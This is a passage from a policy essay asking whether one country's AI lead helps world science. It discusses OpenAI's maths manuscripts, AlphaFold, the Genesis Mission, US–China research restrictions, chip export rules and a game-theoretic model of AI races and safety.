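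Anyone with an internet connection can read the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noted that the ones he looked at were better at citing other authors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But neither can put questions from his own research to the model.

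Readers also have to find out which results are true. Infobae reported that about 42 per cent of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI later corrected others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

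A Lean check guarantees only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the paper. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that govern fluids. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have produced two separate proofs.

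The other bottleneck is the time people need to understand the proofs. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) reports that Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a single AI-generated proof. OpenAI then published a proof of the same conjecture four hours before Kogler posted his. At ten days per manuscript, two specialists would need almost twenty years to get through the remaining 719, although related papers would surely go faster. A country with few mathematicians will benefit from the collection slowly, or wait for others to work through it.

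The release may also discourage mathematicians from sharing their work. Steven Sivek, who belongs to an association of mathematicians that sees AI as a threat, said mathematicians are increasingly reluctant to share unfinished work because someone with a powerful model might solve the problem first. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, accuse OpenAI of using their ideas, which the company denies. If researchers share less because they fear the owners of the best tools, part of the gain from the published results is lost.

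Others were delighted, including Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, who said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. If he is right, the difference between reading the results and running the model will matter more.

OpenAI has also been less open since October. On 26 October it claimed a proof concerning the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the mathematics behind modern particle physics is sound, but it gave the 1,147-page text to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before it is published. That is a reasonable precaution after the withdrawals, but meanwhile nobody else can build on the proof or check it for mistakes.

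### AlphaFold and the open-weight models

AlphaFold is a better example for defending step 3. Google DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by an American company, built it to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and working it out by experiment can take months or years. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 far outperformed other methods in a blind test, in which competitors predicted structures that had already been measured but were withheld from them.

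In 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold's code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of predicted protein structures. The database grew to cover more than 200 million proteins the next year. Google DeepMind reported in late 2025 that over three million researchers in more than 190 countries had used AlphaFold, including over a million in low- and middle-income countries. A biologist needs only a web browser to look up a structure and its confidence score, but using that structure to develop a drug still takes a laboratory and a great deal of money.

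However, AlphaFold is weak evidence for *national* leadership, because DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, which scientists in many countries had been contributing structures to since the 1970s. DeepMind was also less open with AlphaFold 3 than it had been earlier. When it introduced the model in 2024, it offered only a web service with daily limits, and it released the code six months later for non-commercial academic use.

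Chinese companies have gone further in sharing general-purpose tools. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell it. The company did not publish the training data, but *Nature* later printed a peer-reviewed account of how DeepSeek trained R1. A university in Peru or Ghana can run an open-weight model on confidential patient data without sending the data abroad, and the developer cannot later cut off its access to the model.

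Capacity is still a problem, because the full version of R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with several specialised chips. DeepSeek also released small versions that run on an ordinary computer, but they are much less capable. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, though for most scientific work being able to adapt the model probably matters more than that gap. Downloads show only that people have copies of these models. Evidence that scientists in poorer countries have made discoveries with them would be much more useful.

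American companies can share their tools without releasing model weights. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI mentioned a scheme to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models. This spares universities the cost of hardware, but OpenAI can change the terms or end the scheme.

### How the Genesis Mission works

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the main American attempt to turn AI leadership into science, on 24 November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He described it as part of "a race for global technology dominance" and compared it to the Manhattan Project. He wrote that the government would use advances in computing "for the benefit of our Nation", but he promised nothing to other countries.

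Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, used similar language in July 2026, when he told Congress that publicly funded science should bring the largest returns for "all Americans". He claimed to be renewing the original purpose of Vannevar Bush's postwar plan. The historian Patrick McCray sees much more emphasis on getting ahead now than in the postwar vision, which included health and well-being abroad (Riddle, 2026, *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*). According to the public-good argument, the motive matters less than the rules about who may see and use the results.

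The Secretary of Energy is responsible for the programme, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs it. Kratsios coordinates the other agencies. The programme centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific datasets with AI models, software agents that test hypotheses, and robotic laboratories. A scientist could pose a question, have the software book supercomputer time and analyse the results, and then let it start an experiment. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that some such workflows already existed.

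The research covers fusion and nuclear power, biotechnology, critical materials, quantum computing and chips. The Department of Energy's overview, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), lists "energy dominance, discovery science, and national security" as the programme's aims. The programme combines these aims because the department does all three kinds of work. It pays for particle physics and fusion research and, through the National Nuclear Security Administration, looks after America's nuclear weapons. Some of the laboratories that lead Genesis projects belong to that agency. The arrangement saves money, because a weapons laboratory's supercomputer can also simulate new materials, but an open science programme then runs on a platform that has to meet military standards of secrecy.

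Under the order, outside researchers who want data, models or computing time must pass vetting and comply with rules on classification, privacy and export controls. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Question Feasibility, Costs of Trump’s Genesis AI Mission*, Gil said in December 2025 that the department will treat a model like the data that went into it. It may share a model trained only on public scientific data, but it will not let private companies have one that incorporates classified information. Gil also said some of the models would be open-weight, and in August 2026 the department invited applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative.

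Trump left the Secretary to decide who owns inventions, including those from experiments run by AI. Research teams typically keep what they invent and the government gets the right to use it, MeriTalk reported from an event with Gil in Chicago in November 2026. A team that patents an invention has to publish a description of it but can decide who may make or sell the product, usually for twenty years and in each country where it holds a patent. Scientists everywhere could learn from the description of a new battery, for example, but a factory in Vietnam might need a licence to build it.

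The order mentions foreign partners in a single sentence, which requires Kratsios to identify opportunities for international scientific collaboration "to the extent appropriate". The terms for allies were still unsettled the following month, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. In Chicago, Gil spoke of making the computing available to scientists across the United States and to "our collaborators around the world". His statement was warmer than anything in the order, but he did not say which collaborators would get access or how much.

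### The first year of Genesis

By November 2026, Gil had reported more than 5,000 proposals and 297 projects. The department had chosen 278 of those projects in July. Universities led 168 of the 278, the department's laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest was a three-year, $60 million project to build and run nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. The department warned that selection was not a commitment to pay, because it still had to negotiate each award.

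The sums in the table come mainly from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The figures for individual awards come from the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) and Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). Adding all these figures together would probably count some money twice, since the awards are likely part of the agencies' commitments.

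| Source of money | Amount | Purpose or status |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Commitments to the whole programme |
| Industry partners | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and other contributions |
| Energy Department awards, December 2025 | $320 million | AI for science projects, largely at national laboratories |
| Energy Department awards, October 2026 | $159 million | 12 second-phase projects |
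| White House request for the department's AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | Both chambers of Congress rejected it |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | About $467.8 million | Ceiling for Genesis work in three offices |

In late November Congress had still not agreed on a budget for 2027, and the department was running on a temporary measure due to expire on 11 December. Gil said a lack of money was limiting the programme. The industry figure may be too high, because a company that donates access to its own models can value the gift at a price few customers would pay.

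A more serious question for step 2, the claim that leadership speeds up science, is how much of the money is new. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that most of the money for the first two rounds of awards came from the Energy Department's regular annual budget or from funds that its laboratories use for their own research, with a smaller contribution from Trump's 2025 budget law. On the blog of a company that sells services to grant applicants, Almeida (2026) wrote that the department had cut nuclear physics budgets by about a third to pay for Genesis, although Congress had kept the science budget fairly steady. The blog is a weak source for such a large claim, but others had similar worries. An observer of the department told the journalist Adrian Cho, "We can’t abandon the rest of science." Cho also reported fears that the department's Office of Science, which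 spends about $8.2 billion a year, would shrink.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised a separate allegation in July when she asked Kratsios about reports that the administration was taking nearly $1 billion from the National Science Foundation for a project his office supported. She also asked whether that money was part of Genesis. Kratsios denied the allegations and said he did not know the details of the foundation's budget, according to FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*. Gil has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

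Some of this disagreement may be about words. If the Office of Science was already funding AI research and now calls it Genesis, nobody has lost anything or gained much. If the money used to support a nuclear physicist's students, the programme has taken it from other science. Comparing spending by field before and after November 2025 would show which happened more often.

In January 2026, Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned that the government was ending a programme whose grant he had hoped to renew. He then won Genesis money to design genomes with AI, which his laboratory was already doing. A colleague who did equally good biology without AI would have been less likely to find new funding. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios himself said in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.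 So Genesis could meet its own goals while the United States produced less science overall.

Gil's figures for the first year cover proposals, projects, partners and money. These are inputs, and they don't show that a reactor design works or that an enzyme does what the model predicted. It would be unfair to expect much more from teams selected in July. But the programme aims to double the "productivity and impact" of about $1 trillion a year in American research within a decade, and Gil's department will need a convincing way to measure that. The number of results that other laboratories have reproduced or engineers have put to use would be a better measure than the number of papers, since AI makes papers easy to produce, as the OpenAI release shows.

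### What China and Europe offer

China's government talks much more than the US government about developing countries, and it mainly offers them help with building capacity. The 5,000 training places that Xi announced in July 2026 come to 1,000 a year. Shared equally among the roughly 130 developing countries in the Group of 77, that would be seven or eight people per country each year. That is small compared with the need, but one more AI specialist would make a noticeable difference to a weather service or university department that has only three.

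Xi's other offer, a weather-warning system for 30 countries, could be very valuable where people get little warning of storms. Its value will depend on whether local forecasters can adjust and repair the system themselves. If they cannot, China keeps control of something they rely on in an emergency. Companies such as DeepSeek instead give general-purpose models to everyone, but they do not train anyone to use them.

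Europe has a close equivalent in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which about 35 countries support, began running an AI forecasting model alongside its conventional one in February 2025. It publishes the forecasts and the trained model. The AI model can produce a global forecast in minutes on a single specialised chip, whereas the conventional model needs a supercomputer. Anyone who runs the AI model still needs an accurate picture of the current weather to start from. The Centre publishes this too, but producing it takes satellites, weather stations and a great deal of computing.

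The European model is closer to a public good than China's system for 30 countries, because no government has to be on good terms with Europe to use it. China's approach may do more for a country whose weather service has nobody who can install the European model. Neither approach depends on having the world's best general-purpose AI, and the Centre has no frontier model. It shares its work because weather crosses borders and its members have long pooled their observations.

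### Evidence from countries without frontier models

India, which uses many frontier models but has not built one, offers the clearest evidence that these benefits reach other countries. In 2025 its agriculture ministry sent monsoon forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers, up to four weeks before the rains. The forecasts combined the European Centre's AI model with Google's NeuralGCM, whose code is public, and Indian rainfall records. Researchers first tested the models on past monsoons to find which predicted the start of the rains well enough to help farmers.

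All three kinds of sharing contributed. Developers had published the tools, Indian officials and their academic partners had the capacity to test and adapt them, and the farmers needed only a mobile phone to get the results. But India has a large weather service and many skilled programmers, so its success is weaker evidence of what Malawi or Laos could do with the same models. Sending farmers messages also does not prove that they planted at a better time or earned more.

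AlphaFold's million users in poorer countries are further evidence of reach, but with a similar weakness. A researcher who opened the database once counts the same as one who used it to design a malaria vaccine. A better study would trace a published structure or an open model to a treatment, crop or product that people in a poorer country use. It would also have to assess whether they would have got it as soon if no single country had been in the lead, because AlphaFold and the Indian forecasts both drew on decades of international work.

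Even the basic numbers may be hard to get for Genesis. The order requires the Secretary of Energy to report to the president each year on publications, scientific advances and student participation, with the first report due by 24 November 2026. It does not require him to count the foreign researchers who use the platform or the inventions that people in other countries can afford.

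## What does protecting a lead cost science?

Outside researchers must pass vetting before they can use the Genesis Mission's data and computers. American policy on most university science has been more relaxed since September 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive states that the results of federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that wanted to keep a project secret had to classify it, and had to consider doing so before awarding the money, so scientists would usually know from the start whether they could publish.

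Reagan took espionage seriously. Eastern Bloc countries were collecting American technology for their armies, and universities were a small but significant target. But he relied on a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, which found that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American technology, but little of it through universities or open publication.

The directive has always had a gap. Reagan ruled out other restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and export-control law is one such statute. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early commentary, pointed to a loophole that would let the administration bring back controls. Universities were still asking the government to reaffirm the policy in 2001, according to *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research*, a handout from COGR, an association of research universities. AAU's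 *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces a Defense Department memorandum that reaffirmed it for research under military contracts.

The policy still protects a lot of AI research. A university group can generally publish a new training method without a licence, whoever reads it. But Reagan's definition excluded proprietary research and product development, which include most work on frontier models. He was also writing about information, whereas many of the government's later restrictions apply to people, money and machines.

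### How restrictions slow research

Only people with a security clearance can check a classified result or build on it, so mistakes last longer and other laboratories may repeat the work. Export controls can keep equipment from foreign laboratories. They also affect American laboratories, because US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. A professor may leave a foreign student off a project to avoid applying for a licence.

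Visa rules reduce the supply of researchers. In May 2020 President Trump barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian research to military use. Funding rules require applicants for federal grants to report foreign posts and income. In 2022 Congress also told agencies to refuse money to anyone in a foreign recruitment programme that it considered malign. Even scientists who break no rules may drop Chinese partners for fear that an error on a form could end their careers.

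Governments can also stop cooperating with each other. The US-China Science and Technology Agreement, 45 years old in 2024, was the first agreement the two countries made after normalising relations (Lim, 2024). It lapsed before they renewed it for five years in December 2024. The new version covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, so it offers little to AI researchers. The agreement covers work between government agencies, and universities can still collaborate without it.

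### The investigations of 2018

The measures that researchers have studied most closely began in 2018. On 20 August, Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to investigate foreign influence and undisclosed foreign money. In November, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage.

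*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known NIH cases involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90 per cent of the cases concerned China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that under the China Initiative the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. Most of the academic cases were about failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. In the best-known case, police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed, and a year later prosecutors dropped every charge.

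The Justice Department dropped the name in early 2022, but other agencies kept investigating. The National Science Foundation suspended 24 grants and ended 16 between 2019 and October 2023, AAJA Voices reported.

Jia and colleagues studied how the investigations affected scientists who were never accused of anything. Their sample was more than 113,000 heads of research groups in medicine and the life sciences at American institutions. Of these, 35,140 had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The other 78,086 had published with foreign colleagues but never with anyone in China. They compared how each group's output changed after 2018, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If both groups' output would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra fall in the first group's output is the effect of the investigations.

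The scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1 per cent fewer papers in PubMed, the main medical database, than the comparison suggests they would have. Citations to their papers fell by 10.1 per cent. The drop appeared at most institutions, including those with no publicly known case. Scientists did not replace the lost Chinese collaborations with new ones elsewhere.

Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, who described how this happened. NIH had suspended funding for two of them for several years, and one of those two had nearly closed the laboratory. Others had lost access to equipment or to good graduate students in China. Several had changed topics, and two thought they had done their best work with Chinese colleagues.

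### The loss on the Chinese side

*Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison between 23,662 Chinese researchers who had relied heavily on American co-authors and 17,858 who had relied on European ones. It covers fields from medicine to computer science between 2013 and 2021. After 2018 the first group published only about 1 per cent fewer papers, but their citations fell by 6 per cent and their papers in the most-cited journals by about 9 per cent.

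These researchers soon found new co-authors, but with weaker records on average. Researchers in the top third by earlier citations lost about 16 citations a year from a base of 118, while those in the bottom third published as much as before. Losses were also larger in fields that Americans dominated, presumably because good partners were hard to find elsewhere.

Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate from these results that researchers across China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the restrictions, instead of 60,000. China's rise in these journals continued despite the restrictions.

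An American official who cares only about the lead might call this a success. The damage per affected researcher was similar in the two countries, but in 2018 about 146,000 Chinese researchers were working with Americans, and only 99,000 Americans were working with Chinese researchers. Jia and colleagues also found that the fields hit hardest by the investigations later grew more slowly in both countries. A policy like this could therefore widen the American lead while the world gets less science. In that case, step 4, the claim that protecting the lead does not undo its benefits for science, would hold for national security but not for humanity.

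### How much of this did security policy cause?

These studies are good evidence that something damaged research by people with US-China ties after 2018, but weaker evidence about which policy was responsible. Aghion and colleagues treat all the American restrictions of that year as a single shock, so they cannot say what the United States would have gained by keeping the NIH inquiries and dropping the prosecutions.

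The pandemic is the most obvious rival explanation, because China closed its borders for much longer than most countries. Jia and colleagues answer that the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money. The early start makes the pandemic a less likely explanation, but it is surprising that quality had already dropped in 2019, because most papers published that year must have rested on work from before Collins wrote his letter.

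The papers may have been as good as ever but cited by fewer people. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this from a decline in quality. Aghion and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Flynn and others, which found that Chinese authors cited American work less after the China Initiative. American scientists with Chinese partners probably had more Chinese readers to lose, so part of the 10 per cent may be lost readership. That would still harm science, since a result nobody reads does little good, but worse research would harm it more.

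In the American study, the fall in citations is almost twice as large before Jia and colleagues adjust for the scientists' earlier productivity and Asian heritage. In the Chinese study, Aghion and colleagues say another team using a similar design found a considerably smaller effect. Neither study is specifically about AI, where researchers post most papers online immediately and companies do much of the leading work.

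### Fear, departures and co-authorship

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin researchers at American universities online. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for them. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to say so. Yet 89 per cent of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

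These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists in general. Xie and colleagues did the survey for a group founded in response to Chen's arrest and could not draw a random sample. They warn that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. Sixty-seven per cent cited government investigations as a reason for their fear, but 65 per cent cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which was rising during the pandemic.

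Not all scientists who consider leaving do so. Stanford SCCEI, a university centre that studies the Chinese economy, reports that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 per cent after 2018 and that two-thirds of those who left moved to China. But returns to China had been growing for years as Chinese universities offered more money and prestige. By 2018 they were three to five times as common as in 2005–2010, depending on the scientists' seniority and field. Xie and colleagues stress that the number who return is still very small compared with the number who stay.

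The same seems to be true in AI. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did. But even a few departures can matter. Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a centre for computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he was returning to China, and later headed Peking University's AI institute. An article thanking Trump for sending him home circulated widely on Chinese social media, though Zhu may have had other reasons for leaving.

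Joint research has declined more clearly. Co-authorship between American and Chinese researchers in critical technologies, including AI, peaked in 2019 after decades of growth, according to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI. The United States is still China's largest research partner. In AI alone, the number of joint papers rose by only 2.1 per cent from 2020 to 2021, the slowest growth since 2010, according to Stanford's 2023 AI Index. ASPI attributes much of the wider decline to security policies. The timing is consistent with this, but the decline could also be because China now has many more good researchers of its own, who need American partners less.

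### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Export controls on chips affect research capacity. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded by renting chips in other countries, which American rules did not clearly forbid. The Institute for Progress estimated that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

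On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to close this route. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump spoke in Shenzhen. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s.

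The main provisions in the table come from Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). "Chinese company" means any company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

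| Case | Does anyone need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A supplier knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP | Yes |
| A data centre abroad already has the chips and starts to serve a Chinese company above the threshold | Yes |
| A local company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil buys advanced chips | Yes |
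| An American company ships chips to its own site in one of those five countries | No, unless it will serve Chinese companies above the threshold, but it must report monthly |
| A buyer in the United Arab Emirates orders chips | Yes, unless only preapproved organisations take part |

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. If a data centre will not identify its customers, the supplier must assume the worst. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and that commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt. Officials will judge licence applications case by case.

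The rule does not stop a scientist in Kuala Lumpur from renting computing time, and a Chinese university group that rents a few dozen chips abroad would be far below the threshold. The effect on researchers in the five named countries is less direct. The new licence requirement covers all end users there, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so a university in São Paulo that wants its own advanced chips will presumably have to apply for a licence or rent from an American cloud company. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* described the result as a two-tier market, with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

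President Biden's administration had planned for this problem. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed small orders without a licence, including those from universities and research organisations, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, which is about 1,700 H100s and far more than most universities could afford. The government never enforced that rule, and the new one abolishes it, including the exception for small orders. The new rule also abolishes the Biden administration's licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models.

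The larger cost to science may come through open-weight models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, citing the White House, said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. If Chinese companies can no longer rent enough chips, they may release weaker models or release them later, which would also hurt scientists in Peru or Ghana who rely on free Chinese models. American companies could fill the gap with their own open models, but so far the Chinese ones have been stronger.

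Fedasiuk supports the rule but thinks its success depends entirely on enforcement. The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and had backed a bill to give it the power to regulate such services. Analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* found drafting errors and an odd loophole that still lets Chinese companies lease data centres inside the United States.

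### China's own restrictions

Xi's appeal to other countries not to overstretch the concept of national security would be more persuasive if his own government followed it. Under a 2021 law, anyone who wants to send "important data" out of China may need a security review first, and separate rules limit the export of human genetic material and data. In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut off foreign universities' access to some of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

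Beijing has also given international science less prominence in its planning. The Quincy Institute found that the five-year plan for 2016–2020 included a separate programme for it, but the next two plans have no such section. The institute warns against concluding that China no longer values cooperation. Scientists now face restrictions from both countries. A joint medical study can fail because the American partner fears an investigation or because the Chinese partner cannot send the data. The fall in co-authorship does not show how often each happened.

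### When is protection worth the cost?

The case for protection rests on how the Chinese state can obtain and use technology, not on how well the China Initiative was run. Chinese companies have little power to refuse the state, since a 2017 law requires organisations to support its intelligence work. American trade officials concluded in 2018 that China had pressed foreign companies to hand over technology in return for access to its market. A Chinese scientist who improves a vision system cannot stop the army from using it to guide drones, whatever her intentions.

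Undisclosed foreign funding is also a real problem, because an agency may be paying for work that another government has already bought. But the China Initiative was meant to catch spies, and only a small share of its cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that investigators had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China. Supporters could reply that the best spies are never caught and that much valuable transfer is legal. Both points are fair, but prosecuting professors over disclosure forms does little to catch skilled spies or limit legal transfers.

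CSIS, a Washington think tank, accepts that limiting Chinese access to American research may be worth it for security reasons, whatever the wider effects, provided that policymakers know the downsides. That seems right for things a rival cannot easily get elsewhere, such as weapons designs, the unpublished methods of AI companies and, most clearly, advanced chips, where China is further behind than it is in AI models. Limits are much harder to defend for research that scientists intend to publish. Researchers in China will read the paper anyway, so the American government gains a few months at most and may lose the people who would have written later papers. Students from China earned 17 per cent of American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020.

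## What do models of technology races say about safety?

The fifth step of the argument is that competing for the lead leaves room for enough safety work. This is hard to test directly because nobody has yet finished a race to very advanced AI, so economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such races. The decision matrices of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum let each country choose only whether to race, but most of the models below also let it choose how careful to be while racing.

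### How careful can a leader afford to be?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a simple model that later researchers have extended. It assumes that the first true AI will be very powerful, so every team wants to build it first. The race works as follows:

1. Each team has a fixed capability, c.
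2. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins by building the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.
5. A team gets 1 point if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

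Enmity, e, measures how much worse it is for a team to lose to a rival than to win. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work with probability s − D, which is also its expected score. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower gets 1 − e when it does. The follower is indifferent when

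s − D = s(1 − e), which gives s = D/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of D/e if its lead, D, is less than e, and complete safety if D is at least e. When D is less than e, a safety level above D/e would tempt the follower to overtake, while a lower one would add risk that the leader doesn't need to take to win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
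|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

The model supports part of the case for both extending the United States' lead and improving relations with China. Starting from e = 1, either doubling the lead or halving enmity would raise the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4.

One policy may change both the lead and enmity. Suppose the lead (D) is 0.2 and enmity (e) is 0.4, so the leader's safety is 0.5. The leading country then doubles its lead to 0.4 by cutting off its rival's supply of chips. If the rival comes to see defeat as no better than a disaster, enmity rises to 1 and safety falls to 0.4. A larger lead makes the race safer only if it grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

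The formula also does not depend on which country is ahead. In the model, a Chinese lead of 0.4 is as safe as an American one, and a country that is behind makes the race more dangerous by catching up. Anyone who thinks an American victory would be better in itself needs a separate argument. No one can convert the current American lead of some months into a value of D, so the model can be used to predict whether a change would make the race safer, but not to estimate how safe the race is now.

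### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. Since a team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions, a high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. They then compare three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

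| Teams | µ | e | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When every team knows all the capabilities, the danger rises because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. But when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, it falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

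The more surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know nothing about their positions. Such a team only slightly improves its chance of winning by skimping on safety, and it adds to the risk in every case where it would have won anyway. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a much stronger reason to skimp. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on µ and e, as the table shows.

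Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is less true now that evaluators publish estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. The result also poses a problem for Sarah Kreps's proposal that rivals should be able to follow each other's progress, at least if they use the information only to decide how hard to race.

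### When luck matters

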